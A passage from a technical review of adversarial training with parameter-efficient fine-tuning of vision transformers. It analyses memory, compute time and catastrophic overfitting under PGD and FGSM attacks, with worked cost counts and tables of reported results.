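∂L/∂x = Wᵀg  ∂L/∂W = gxᵀ  ∂L/∂b = g

Only the formula for the weight gradient contains the layer's input x, so if W is frozen, the software can discard x as soon as the forward pass has used it. The attack needs only ∂L/∂x, which it passes back from layer to layer until it reaches the image. *Accelerating Adversarial Perturbation by 50% with Semi-backward Propagation* (Bu, 2022) therefore switched off all parameter gradients during the attack. With PGD on a ResNet-50, this reduced memory use by about 5%.

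The saving is limited because the nonlinear steps need stored activations even when every parameter is frozen. LayerNorm and the nonlinear function in the MLP each need their input. Attention needs the queries, keys, values and attention weights, which determine how much each token takes from every other token. ViT-B computes 12 sets of attention weights in parallel, so each token has 12 × 65 = 780 of them in these experiments.

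A simple count for one block of ViT-B, measured in vectors of length 768 per token, shows how much a frozen block can discard.

| Activation | Size | Needed when all weights are frozen? |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to the two LayerNorms | 2 | yes |
| Queries, keys and values | 3 | yes |
| Attention weights | about 1 | yes |
| Input to the MLP's nonlinear function | 4 | yes |
| Shared input to W_Q, W_K and W_V | 1 | no |
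| Input to W_O | 1 | no |
| Input to the first MLP layer | 1 | no |
| Input to the second MLP layer | 4 | no |

Full fine-tuning stores all 17 vectors per token in each block, while a frozen block requires only ten. For a batch of 128 images, the 17 vectors take up 4.9 GiB, so a batch of about this size would account for most of the 5.60 GiB. The number of vectors depends on the software, since some programs recompute the attention weights or the output of the nonlinear function instead of storing them.

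By this count, memory use depends on the type of module as well as the number of trained parameters. BitFit can discard the inputs of all the linear layers because the gradient for a bias doesn't contain x. LoRA needs x to train its matrix A, so it has to keep the input of every layer it adapts. As Yuan and colleagues describe it, standard LoRA adapts every matrix in the block except W_O, so it can discard only the input to W_O. This helps explain why LoRA saved so little memory in the measurements with ViT-B. An adapter needs its own input and the short vector inside its bottleneck, but the frozen layers around it can discard their inputs.

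If BitFit could discard seven of every 17 activations, its peak in the same ViT-B experiment would be about 3.6 GiB, compared with 6.1 GiB for LoRA. Wang and colleagues did not test BitFit, and measurements on ViT-g suggest the saving could be smaller. When Mercea and colleagues trained LoRA modules on all of ViT-g's linear layers, they needed only 0.17 GB more than BitFit's 4.69 GB. LoRA's 18 million parameters and their optimiser data could account for most of that difference. The difference may be this small because their software recomputed some activations for LoRA instead of storing them.

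### Why linear probing loses its memory advantage

Linear probing takes very little memory when the images are not adversarial. The gradient for the head's weights is (p − y)hᵀ, where h is the feature vector from the frozen backbone, p is the list of predicted probabilities, and y marks the correct class. Computing this gradient does not require a backward pass through the backbone, so the software can discard each block's activations once the next block has used them.

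Mercea and colleagues measured 4.09 GB of memory for linear probing with ViT-g, 0.08 GB more than running the model without training. BitFit needed 0.68 GB more than running the model without training, although it trains less than a thousandth of the parameters. Almost all of that extra memory must hold activations, since the backward pass has to reach biases throughout the network.

With ordinary images, a user can compute the features once and then remove the backbone from memory. The ViT-B features of all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images take about 154 MB. This works only if the images stay the same in every epoch, without random cropping or similar changes.

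In adversarial training the features can't be computed in advance, because the worst perturbation depends on the current head. Training on one batch with a PGD attack takes the following steps:

1. The backbone and head process the current images, and the software keeps the activations that the input gradient needs from every block.
2. The backward pass starts at the class scores and goes through the head, which gives the gradient Wᵀ(p − y) with respect to the features.
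3. It continues through all the frozen blocks to the pixels, using the stored activations.
4. The attack changes the images, frees the activations and repeats the process until it has taken all its steps.
5. The backbone computes the features of the final images without keeping activations, and the optimiser updates the head.

Memory use peaks in steps 1 to 3. The update in step 5 takes as little memory as it does in ordinary linear probing, but the graphics card must have enough memory for the attack. Adversarial linear probing should therefore need about as much memory as adversarial BitFit. With ViT-g, this would add roughly 0.7 GB for each image in the batch, or 11 GB for 16 images.

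Linear probing still avoids storing weight gradients and optimiser state for the backbone, and it can discard the inputs of the frozen linear layers, but its memory advantage over other parameter-efficient methods nearly disappears. Training only the last few blocks has the same problem, because the attack's gradient must pass through the earlier blocks even though their parameters are frozen.

### Methods that avoid the backward pass through the backbone

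Some methods reduce memory by training a small network beside the frozen backbone. Mercea and colleagues designed one called Low-rank Side Adaptation (LoSA). If bᵢ is the output of the backbone's block i, each layer of the side network computes

yᵢ = gᵢ(bᵢ + yᵢ₋₁) + yᵢ₋₁

Here gᵢ is a small trainable module, and the starting value y₀ is the backbone's final output. During training, gradients pass through the side network but not into the backbone. On ViT-g, LoSA needed 4.19 GB, about as much memory as linear probing, and was more accurate on three large photo datasets.

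The saving was larger for video, where each input had 4,096 tokens. With the one-billion-parameter model, full fine-tuning needed more than the graphics card's 16 GB, a method that trains adapters inside the backbone needed 11.47 GB, and LoSA needed 4.92 GB. With a four-billion-parameter model, LoSA needed 12.54 GB.

An attack on the adapted model removes most of this advantage. The image affects the loss only through the outputs of the backbone, so the input gradient is

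∂L/∂x = Σᵢ (∂bᵢ/∂x)ᵀ · ∂L/∂bᵢ

The side network provides ∂L/∂bᵢ, which here accounts for every direct use of bᵢ there. But each term also contains ∂bᵢ/∂x, and multiplying by it requires a backward pass through the backbone up to block i. If the software blocks gradients at the backbone, as LoSA does in ordinary training, the attack receives no gradient.

The same applies to selective adapter freezing (SAFE), which stops training the less important adapters early. *Not All Adapters Matter* (Son, Son and colleagues, 2024) used it to shorten the backward pass in language models, where activations took up 76% of the memory in ordinary fine-tuning. An attack that uses the gradient with respect to the input would need the full backward pass again.

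An attack that doesn't use gradients, such as Square Attack, would avoid storing activations, but it has to run the model many times. Replacing the gradient with an approximation is risky because it can make a fragile model look robust, as happened in the prompt-tuning experiments of Eskandar and colleagues.

### Recomputing activations

Activation checkpointing reduces memory without changing the gradient, so it can be used when computing an attack as well as when updating the parameters. It stores only some activations, such as the input of each block, and repeats part of the forward pass to recompute the others during the backward pass.

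For ViT-B and a batch of 128 images, checkpointing that stores the 12 block inputs and recomputes one block at a time would reduce activation memory from about 4.9 to 0.7 GiB. The weights, gradients and optimiser state would bring the total for full fine-tuning to about 1.6 GiB plus overhead. Freezing nearly all the parameters would then save almost 40%, compared with 10% without checkpointing. Wang and colleagues also point out that parameters take up a larger share of total memory when checkpointing is used.

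This requires an extra forward pass for every backward pass, including the attack's. A related method for language models, MEFT, reconstructs activations from the outputs of later layers. Son and colleagues found that, in ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA, MEFT reduced memory from 20.35 to 11.15 GB but increased computation by 89%.

Quantising the frozen weights, which means storing them with fewer bits, would help less in the ViT-B experiment. Using 16 bits instead of 32 would save 0.16 GiB, or about 2% of the measured peak. Quantising the activations could save much more, but rounding errors could change the input gradient and weaken the attack. Testing the finished model with a full-precision attack would then be important.

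### Storage for each task

The parameter count is a much better guide to storage after training, because models adapted with parameter-efficient methods can share one backbone. The next table uses the parameter counts from Hua and colleagues' Caltech256 experiments, with 32-bit numbers and a head for 257 classes. The last column assumes 100 tasks with 257 classes each and includes one shared backbone for the first four methods.

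| Method | Storage per task | Storage for 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 0.8 MB | 0.42 GB |
| BitFit | 1.2 MB | 0.46 GB |
| LoRA | 3.1 MB | 0.66 GB |
| Adapters | 7.9 MB | 1.13 GB |
| Full fine-tuning | 344 MB | 34.4 GB |

Parameter-efficient methods save no storage for a single task, because the user still needs the whole backbone. They do save storage if the user keeps the original model alongside a robust version. Based on the parameter counts that Yuan and colleagues report for ViT-B on CIFAR-10, the robust version adds 341 MB with full fine-tuning and 19 MB with FullLoRA.

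Sharing a backbone also requires keeping the modules separate from it. A LoRA model with merged weights is as large as a fully fine-tuned one. A user who wants small files and the speed of a merged model therefore has to store the LoRA matrices and merge them when loading the task.

SAFT must store both the values and the positions of its trained weights. Its 3.1 million values for ViT-B take 12.4 MB, and a simple list that marks the positions with one bit per model parameter adds 10.7 MB. The total of 23 MB is more than the 19 MB for LoRA in the same experiments, even though LoRA trains more parameters (4.7 million). Compressing the list of positions would make SAFT's file smaller than LoRA's.

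## Why do the methods not shorten the generation of adversarial examples?

Parameter-efficient methods don't shorten the generation of adversarial examples because the attack needs the gradient with respect to the image. Computing that gradient takes the same work whether or not the network's parameters are frozen. Freezing them saves time only in the update that follows the attack. With the usual seven attack steps, the update is less than a fifth of the work, so even linear probing shortens training by only about 11%.

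### The cost of one training step

Most of the computation in a transformer or convolutional network consists of multiplying by weight matrices. A layer with weights W and input x can need three matrix multiplications: Wx in the forward pass, Wᵀg in the input-gradient pass and gxᵀ in the weight-gradient pass, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Each involves every entry of W once per token, so they take about the same number of operations. Bu gives this number as 2BTM, where B is the number of images in the batch, T the number of tokens or positions per image, and M the number of weights in the layer. One such pass through the whole network can therefore serve as a unit of computation.

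Each PGD step takes one forward pass and one input-gradient pass, so if each pass counts as one unit of compute, an attack with K steps takes 2K units. The update then needs a new forward pass on the finished adversarial examples. Full fine-tuning adds an input-gradient pass and a weight-gradient pass, so its update takes 3 units. BitFit, adapters and LoRA also have to send the gradient back through the network to reach their parameters in the first block, but computing their parameter gradients takes little work, so the update takes about 2 units. Linear probing needs only the features and the error at the output, so its update takes 1 unit. Ko (2025), in *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think*, derives the same 3:2 ratio for full fine-tuning and LoRA.

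| Method | Attack | Update | Total, no attack | Total, K = 1 | Total, K = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 2K | 3 | 3 | 5 | 17 |
| BitFit, adapters, LoRA | 2K | about 2 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| Linear probing | 2K | 1 | 1 | 3 | 15 |

Compared with full fine-tuning, linear probing saves 2/(2K + 3) of the computation, where K is the number of attack steps. The saving is 67% without an attack, 40% with one step, 12% with seven and 5% with twenty. The other methods save half as much. At K = 7, even an update that required no computation would save only 3/17, or 18%.

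The saving is larger with a loss that also uses the unaltered image, such as TRADES. The update then processes two images instead of one and takes about 6 units for full fine-tuning and 2 for linear probing. The attack also needs one extra forward pass to compute the prediction for the unaltered image. By this count, linear probing would save 4 of 21 units, or 19%.

### Semi-backward propagation

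The count applies only if the software doesn't compute weight gradients during the attack, which doesn't use them. Many programs compute them anyway. Each attack step then takes 3 units, and full fine-tuning with PGD-7 takes 24, eight times as much as ordinary training. The common estimate of K + 1 times comes from this case.

Bu proposed semi-backward propagation to avoid the waste. One line of code freezes all parameters before the attack's first forward pass, and the program unfreezes them for the update. The attack finds the same perturbations as before. In theory, each attack step becomes 1.5 times as fast. With a 50-step PGD attack on a ResNet-50, Bu measured speed-ups of 1.36 to 1.48 times in six attack libraries. Several of these libraries already requested only the gradient with respect to the image, but freezing the parameters beforehand still made them faster.

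For full fine-tuning with PGD-7, this change reduces computation from 24 to 17 units, a 29% saving that is more than twice what switching to linear probing saves afterwards. The change also affects comparisons between methods. A program that trains with BitFit, adapters or LoRA has already frozen the large weight matrices, so it skips their gradients automatically. If the full fine-tuning baseline still computes them in every attack step, the parameter-efficient method appears to save a third of the computation (16 units instead of 24), although full fine-tuning could achieve nearly all of that saving too.

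### Measured training times

Zhao and Bagchi timed four methods on an A100 graphics card, with one attack step and with seven. The next table gives their times in minutes for 40 epochs on Caltech256 with a robust Swin-B. The last two columns are calculated from the others. The time for one attack step is a sixth of the difference between the two measured times, because they differ by six steps. The time for the updates is the single-step time minus the time for one attack step.

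| Method | One step | PGD-7 | Per attack step | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 231.4 | 810.3 | 96.5 | 134.9 |
| BitFit | 199.6 | 779.0 | 96.6 | 103.0 |
| Adapters | 198.3 | 796.4 | 99.7 | 98.6 |
| Linear probing | 139.8 | 718.9 | 96.5 | 43.3 |

Each attack step takes a total of 96.5 minutes over the whole run with both full fine-tuning and linear probing, although full fine-tuning trains the whole network and linear probing trains almost none of it. The equal times also show that the full fine-tuning baseline didn't compute weight gradients during the attack, since computing them would have made its attack steps about 50% longer.

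If two units take 96.5 minutes, the updates take 2.8 units for full fine-tuning, 2.1 for BitFit, 2.0 for adapters and 0.9 for linear probing. The predictions were 3, 2, 2 and 1. The weight-gradient pass probably takes somewhat less time than predicted because some operations, such as matching queries with keys in attention, have no weights. This would explain why BitFit saves 3.9% with PGD-7 instead of the predicted 5.9%.

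Zhao and Bagchi's training times without any attack provide a separate check on the last column of the table, which comes only from runs with attacks. Full fine-tuning took 2.26 hours (about 136 minutes) and linear probing took 0.71 hours (about 43 minutes), both within a minute of the values in that column.

With PGD-7, the times rose to 13.50 hours for full fine-tuning and 11.98 hours for linear probing. These were 6.0 and 16.9 times as long as ordinary training, compared with predictions of 5.7 and 15. Linear probing saved about an hour and a half both with and without attacks, which was 69% of full fine-tuning's time without attacks but only 11% with PGD-7.

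The parameter-efficient methods therefore reduce the total time slightly. Saving an hour and a half of A100 time per model may matter to someone who trains many models. The relative saving is much larger when the attack is short. With one attack step, linear probing took 40% less time than full fine-tuning, exactly the reduction expected from the count, and BitFit and adapters took about 14% less.

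The results for ViT-B/16 are similar. Each attack step took about 83.5 minutes with full fine-tuning, BitFit and linear probing, and 85.7 with adapters. With PGD-7, linear probing saved 11.0%, BitFit 4.7% and adapters 2.7%.

Adapters save less time than BitFit with PGD-7 because their extra layers take part in every attack step. On Swin, they take 36 minutes less than full fine-tuning for the updates but 3.2 minutes more for each attack step. If these times stay constant, adapters would take longer than full fine-tuning with 12 or more attack steps.

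Networks trained from scratch show the same pattern. In *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019) report that the attack took 1,813 of the 2,027 minutes (89%) needed to train a CIFAR-10 model with PGD-10. The count gives a similar share, 20 of 23 units (87%). In the paper's other runs, each additional attack step added about 177 minutes.

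Parameter-efficient methods free memory that could allow larger batches, but larger batches would probably not speed up the attack much. Bu's attack with semi-backward propagation took 4.74 seconds for 16 images and 36.6 seconds for 128, so the time per image fell by only about 3%.

### Frozen layers are still part of the gradient

Let J₁, …, Jₙ be the matrices of derivatives of each layer's output with respect to its input, and let z be the class scores. By the chain rule, the gradient that the attack needs is

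∂L/∂x = J₁ᵀ J₂ᵀ ⋯ Jₙᵀ · ∂L/∂z

Every layer between the image and the scores contributes a factor to the gradient with respect to the image. For a linear layer, this factor is Wᵀ, which the program has to apply even if W is frozen. Freezing a layer removes the need to compute its weight gradient, but the image gradient doesn't depend on weight gradients.

Freezing the first half of a network saves more in ordinary training than in adversarial training, because the backward pass can stop at the lowest trainable layer. An update then takes 1 unit of computation for the forward pass and half a unit for each of the two kinds of gradient, 2 in total. Ko used this to speed up ordinary fine-tuning of the language model LLaMA2-7B. Training selected columns of the weight matrices took 6 hours 4 minutes when the columns were spread over all layers and 4 hours 19 minutes when they were all in the upper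 half, but the model's average test score fell from 52.0 to 47.1.

An attack on the input cancels most of this advantage. The update still takes 2 units instead of 3, but each attack step has to backpropagate to the first layer, so the total with PGD-7 is 16 units instead of 17. The time saved by stopping early falls from 33% to 6%.

Some faster attacks approximate the full backward pass instead of computing it. Wang and colleagues describe one called YOPO, which uses an approximation based on the first layer during the inner loop. The approximation doesn't depend on which parameters are frozen, so it can also speed up full fine-tuning.

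### Why stored features don't help

Linear probing on ordinary images can be even faster than the timings suggest if the images stay the same and the program stores their features. For the 40 epochs on Caltech256, this would reduce the time from 43 minutes to little more than one. Adversarial training rules it out, as the memory comparison showed, because the perturbation depends on the current head. For a head with weights W, the attack follows

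∇ₓL = J(x)ᵀ Wᵀ(p − y)

Here p and y are again the predicted probabilities and the label, and J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. Changing the head changes W and p, and therefore the perturbation.

Storing J(x) instead of the features would not solve the problem. A ViT-B has 768 features and a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values, so the matrix would have about 116 million entries and take 462 MB for a single image. The matrix would also be correct only at the original image because the backbone is nonlinear, so the program would need a new one after the first attack step.

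Attacking the stored features directly would take almost no computation, since it would involve only the head, but it is hard to decide which feature changes to allow. The budget ε limits changes to pixel values, and the set of features that an attacker can reach within it has no simple description. Training against feature changes that no permitted image produces could reduce accuracy unnecessarily, and omitting some that an attacker can produce would leave the defence incomplete.

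### Why old adversarial examples go out of date

The attack has to start again for each batch because the worst perturbation depends on the model, which changes during training. Suppose a model computes a linear score w · x with w = (1, −1), and an attacker who can change each input by at most ε wants to lower it. The best perturbation is (−ε, +ε), which lowers the score by 2ε. If training changes the weights to (1, 0.5), the same perturbation lowers the score by only 0.5ε, while a new attack would choose (−ε, −ε) and lower it by 1.5ε.

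A model trained on a fixed set of perturbations could therefore learn to resist those but remain vulnerable to others, like the prompts that Eskandar and colleagues trained against attacks on the wrong network.

The model changes gradually, however, so old perturbations remain partly effective. Zheng and colleagues took adversarial examples from the three preceding epochs of an adversarial training run and tested them on the current model. The transfer ratio was above 0.93 on both of their measures, one based on errors and the other on the loss. Examples made for separately trained models transferred less well.

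The ATTA method starts each attack from the perturbation saved in the previous epoch instead of from the original image. On CIFAR-10, one new step per epoch over ten epochs raised the loss as much as a fresh 12-step attack. Training took about 2 hours instead of 33 and gave comparable robustness.

Zheng and colleagues had to solve two problems to reuse perturbations across epochs. Training usually crops or flips images at random, so a saved perturbation no longer lines up with the image in the next epoch. ATTA records each transformation and reverses it before saving the perturbation. The model also changes quickly early in training, which makes early perturbations nearly useless later, so ATTA discards all saved perturbations at regular intervals and starts again.

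ATTA saves time by reducing the number of attack steps, which it can do with any fine-tuning method. It might work particularly well with parameter-efficient methods if their features change less between epochs. But a new random head changes quickly at first, and fine-tuning has fewer epochs in which perturbations can accumulate. Zheng and colleagues trained from scratch, so their experiments don't show how well ATTA works with parameter-efficient fine-tuning.

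### Why LoRA can be slower than full fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues found that a training step for ViT-B on CIFAR-10 took 1.629 seconds with LoRA, 46% longer than the 1.118 seconds with full fine-tuning. They extrapolate that 40 epochs would take 7.1 hours with LoRA and 4.9 hours with full fine-tuning.

LoRA's additional arithmetic can't account for the difference in training time. At rank 32, LoRA adds 4.7 million weights to a network of 85.2 million, so each forward or input-gradient pass requires about 5.5% more computation. If one unit is the computation in a forward pass through the original network, seven attack steps would take 14.8 units and the update 2.2, for a total of 17. Full fine-tuning also takes 17 units, so LoRA should take about as long.

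Wang and colleagues don't explain the extra time, but studies of ordinary LoRA training suggest a cause. LoRA layers are usually computed as a sequence of separate operations. *zFLoRA* (2025) lists four: multiplying the input by the frozen matrix, multiplying it by A, multiplying that result by B, and adding the two outputs. Together they often take much longer than the amount of arithmetic would suggest.

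In *LoRAFusion*, Zhu, Song and colleagues (2025) measured how much LoRA slows a layer with a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix. LoRA reduced the number of tokens processed per second by about 40% in the forward pass and 36% in the backward pass. The original matrix multiplication took only 59% of the forward time. The two LoRA multiplications took 11%, and simple operations such as scaling the correction and adding it to the output took 30%.

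Most of the delay comes from moving data. A graphics processor has to fetch the layer's input from memory before multiplying it by A, and with a low rank it does little with each value it fetches. Zhu and colleagues express this as the number of operations per byte moved:

I = 1 / (1/r + 1/n + 1/m)

In LoRA's low-rank multiplications, the number of operations per byte moved is always smaller than the rank, so at rank 32 the processor does fewer than 32 operations per byte. An H100, a common data-centre processor, can do about 295 in the time it takes to move one byte, so it spends most of this time waiting for data. LoRA increased the layer's memory traffic by a factor of 2.64. Choosing rank 16 or 32 made little difference, because both require moving the same large inputs and outputs.

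Ko found that LoRA could be slower even in the backward pass, where it avoids computing gradients for the large weight matrices. With GPT-2 medium and four texts of 512 tokens, the forward pass took 48.7 milliseconds with LoRA and 27.5 with full fine-tuning, and the backward pass took 44.7 milliseconds with LoRA and 36.1 with full fine-tuning. The disadvantage was smaller with a larger model and longer inputs. With TinyLlama and 1,024 tokens, LoRA's backward pass was slightly faster than full fine-tuning's, but its forward pass was still slower. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) also reports slower training with LoRA on eight H100 processors, especially at rank 512.

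Adversarial training makes LoRA's delay a bigger problem. In ordinary training, LoRA makes up for some of the delay by computing fewer weight gradients. An attack step needs no weight gradients, even with full fine-tuning, so LoRA saves no time there and its delay lengthens every attack step.

These measurements make the cause plausible, but they can't predict the exact 46% because they come from language models, and the layers that Zhu and colleagues timed are much wider than those of ViT-B. The delay also depends on the software. Zhu and colleagues combined several of the small operations into one, which made LoRA layers 1.27 times as fast on average.

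### Merging LoRA during the attack

LoRA's parameters stay constant while the attack runs, so a program could avoid most of the delay by merging them into the frozen weights for that time, as a user can after training:

1. At the start of each batch, compute W = W₀ + (α/r)BA for every adapted layer.
2. Run all K attack steps on the merged network, which has no separate LoRA operations.
3. Restore the separate matrices and use them to update A and B on the finished adversarial examples.

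The merged network computes the same function up to rounding, so the attack is just as strong. Merging also takes only r multiplications per entry of W, while a forward pass takes one per entry for each token. Wang and colleagues' extrapolation to 40 epochs implies 391 steps per epoch, and so batches of 128 images, or 8,320 tokens. At rank 32, merging would take about 32/8,320, or 0.4%, as many multiplications as a forward pass.

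If LoRA's extra time is spread evenly over all forward and input-gradient passes, merging would reduce the step in Wang and colleagues' experiment from 1.63 to about 1.12 seconds, almost exactly the time for full fine-tuning. This is an estimate from their timings, and they did not test it.

The program would need to keep an unmerged copy of the adapted weights, which takes about 0.3 GiB for ViT-B. It would also have to switch off dropout in the LoRA branch during the attack, since dropout randomly removes some of the branch's inputs. The shortcut doesn't work for LNLoRA, which can't be merged.

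SAFT adds no modules, so it avoids the delay, but at 1.114 seconds per step it isn't faster than full fine-tuning either. The program computes all the weight gradients and then discards those of the frozen weights, which are scattered across the matrices. Wang and colleagues suggest selecting whole rows or attention heads so that the program can skip entire blocks of the calculation. By the count above, this could save at most the weight-gradient pass, which is one unit in 17 with PGD-7.

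### The number of epochs and training images

A method that makes each step slightly faster can still take longer overall if it needs more steps. Zhao and Bagchi needed 40 epochs to train Swin's adapters on Flowers, twice as many as for the other methods. With PGD-7, this took 66.6 minutes, compared with 33.9 for full fine-tuning. The corresponding times for ViT-B/16 were 57.2 and 29.3 minutes, so the adapters seem to have run for twice as many epochs there too, although the description of the experiments mentions this only for Swin.

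LoRA can also need more steps than full fine-tuning in ordinary training. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) reports that a small language model needed 1.56 times as many steps with rank-8 LoRA as with full fine-tuning to reach the same stage of a reasoning task, and 1.13 times as many with rank-64 LoRA. Each figure comes from a single run.

Training the head first, as Robust Linear Initialization does, also adds a lot of time to adversarial training. On Dogs, Zhao and Bagchi needed 749 minutes for PGD linear probing followed by PGD full fine-tuning, compared with 397 for full fine-tuning alone. The first stage updates only the head but takes almost as long as the second because both run the same attack.

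*Efficient Adversarial Training with Data Pruning* (Kaufmann, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes the total training time as proportional to N · M · E, where N is the number of passes through the network per image, M the number of training images and E the number of epochs. Zhao and Bagchi's results fit this well. Full fine-tuning of Swin with PGD-7 took about 0.05 seconds per image per epoch on Dogs, Flowers and CIFAR-10, although the datasets range from 2,040 to 50,000 training images. The number of trained parameters affects only the few passes in N used to update the parameters.

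Kaufmann and colleagues reduced M instead. In single-step adversarial training from scratch on CIFAR-10, randomly removing 20% of the images early on shortened training by 15%, from 30.2 to 25.6 minutes. It also lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.6% to 39.6%, a large drop for a time saving not much greater than that of linear probing with PGD-7.

Reducing the number of attack steps shortens training much more. Replacing PGD-7 with a single step cut full fine-tuning on Caltech256 from 810 to 231 minutes, but the faster training is useful only if the model stays robust enough.

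## Do single-step attacks work when only a few parameters are trained?

Single-step attacks work well with parameter-efficient fine-tuning when the starting model is already robust. Zhao and Bagchi found that replacing PGD-7 with FGSM at ε = 8 lowered robust accuracy by one to two points on average and cut training time to about a quarter. Training a network from scratch with FGSM often leaves it with no robustness. There is very little evidence either way for standard pretrained models.

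### Catastrophic overfitting

A network trained on FGSM examples can become fairly robust and then, within one epoch, lose nearly all its robustness to PGD, a stronger attack. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) named this catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) tracked it in a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

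FGSM is certain to find the worst perturbation only if the loss is linear within the budget, so that the input gradient is the same everywhere. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure how nearly this holds with a quantity they call gradient alignment:

E[ cos(∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y)) ]

Here η is random noise within the budget, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. During the collapse, gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05, so the gradient at the original image was almost useless for choosing the direction of a full-size step.

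This collapse is hardly visible in the training loss. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a similar network every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while natural accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust. Along the straight line from this average to the collapsed weights, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but the network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness. Training therefore does almost nothing to pull the weights back.

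### Random initialisation and GradAlign

Wong and colleagues found a simple remedy, which is to start the single step from a random point inside the budget:

δ = P( η + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y)) )

Each entry of η is a random number between −ε and ε, and P clips the result to the budget. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, robust accuracy was 0.00% without the random start, 44.01% with it, and 46.06% with a slightly larger step of α = 10. PGD-7 with the same accelerated training methods reached 50.69%, but took 68.8 minutes instead of 12.2.

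Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that the random start mainly makes the perturbations shorter, whereas Wong and colleagues thought it helped by making them more varied. With ε = 8 and α = 10, a typical perturbation is about as long as one that changes every pixel value by 7. When both runs were stopped early, FGSM with a step of 7 and no random start gave 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% with the random start. A shorter perturbation stays closer to the image, where the linear approximation is better.

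In the same ResNet-18, the random start raised the largest workable budget from ε = 6 to ε = 9, but robust accuracy was 0% at ε = 10. The random start can also fail when training runs longer. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70 but did not prevent it.

GradAlign, the remedy that Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed, adds a penalty for low gradient alignment to the loss:

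λ · E[ 1 − cos(∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y)) ]

The penalty prevented catastrophic overfitting on CIFAR-10 even at ε = 32. But it contains a gradient, which the program has to differentiate with respect to the parameters. This double backpropagation made FGSM training take about three times as long.

Pan lists accuracies under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. FGSM training with a random start averaged 43.09%, with a standard deviation of 5.33 points across runs, and GradAlign averaged 47.99%. PGD training reached 44.33%, or 50.49% with averaged weights. Pan's own single-step method, which resets the weights to their running average when robustness drops, reached 50.45%.

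### FGSM fine-tuning at growing budgets

Zhao and Bagchi fine-tuned the robust Swin-B on Caltech256 for 40 epochs using plain FGSM, with no random start or penalty, at budgets of up to ε = 32. The table gives peak robust accuracy (%) under PGD-10 after training with PGD-7 / FGSM. The last row is based on their training curves.

| Budget | Full fine-tuning | Adapters | BitFit | Linear probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
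| ε = 4 | 64.52 / 63.64 | 74.76 / 74.52 | 73.02 / 72.85 | 71.41 / 71.30 |
| ε = 8 | 50.42 / 50.13 | 57.78 / 56.86 | 57.42 / 55.50 | 53.43 / 52.30 |
| ε = 12 | 40.90 / 37.67 | 46.06 / 41.54 | 44.97 / 39.43 | – |
| ε = 16 | 34.45 / 24.45 | 37.14 / 26.87 | 35.36 / 24.14 | 31.07 / 27.23 |
| ε = 24 | 2.94 / 9.10 | 25.73 / 5.93 | 23.69 / 9.13 | 17.84 / 11.94 |
| ε = 32 | – | – | – | 10.88 / 5.01 |
| FGSM overfits from | ε = 12 | ε = 16 | ε = 24 | not by ε = 32 |

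No method overfitted at ε = 4 or ε = 8. For comparison, Zhao and Bagchi trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on Caltech256 with FGSM at ε = 8, and it ended with almost no robustness to PGD. At larger budgets, the methods that train fewer parameters stayed stable for longer.

Even when training was stable, however, FGSM could produce much lower robust accuracy than PGD. Linear probing never collapsed at ε = 32, but it reached only 5.01% robust accuracy with FGSM, against 10.88% with PGD. BitFit was stable at ε = 16, yet its robust accuracy was 11.2 points lower with FGSM than with PGD. That drop was slightly larger than the drops for adapters and full fine-tuning, which both overfitted. The table understates the damage from overfitting because it shows each run's best checkpoint, which can come from before the collapse. BitFit's stability would help more if the final checkpoint were used.

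Zhao and Bagchi attribute the remaining gap to the strength of the attack. On the linear-probing models, they found that FGSM and PGD-7 perturbations pointed in increasingly different directions as the budget grew. FGSM also raised the loss less than PGD did. A single step of size 32 approximates the worst perturbation poorly, even when the network has not learned to exploit the attack's weakness.

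### Does freezing the features prevent the collapse?

Zhao and Bagchi suggest that training few parameters acts as regularisation and keeps the model away from the solutions that fool FGSM. The order of the methods fits this hypothesis, although the comparison doesn't include LoRA.

For linear probing, there is a more specific reason. The input gradient is J(x)ᵀWᵀ(p − y), where J(x) contains the derivatives of the frozen features and W contains the head's weights. With two classes, the gradient's direction depends only on J(x) and the difference between the two rows of W. Training can change that difference, but not how quickly J(x) varies around an image. If the robust backbone is nearly linear within the perturbation budget, the head can do little to make the loss strongly nonlinear. BitFit, adapters and full fine-tuning can all change J(x).

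*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that, after catastrophic overfitting, a network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share. This also fits the hypothesis, because a backbone can't lose those features if its weights are frozen.

Training only a few parameters does not guarantee stability. Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced catastrophic overfitting in a network with a single convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had turned into an edge detector that amplified noise. Setting it to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its level before the overfitting. The effect that trained parameters can have on the input gradient may therefore matter more than their number. Training the same number of parameters in different parts of the same network would help separate the two explanations.

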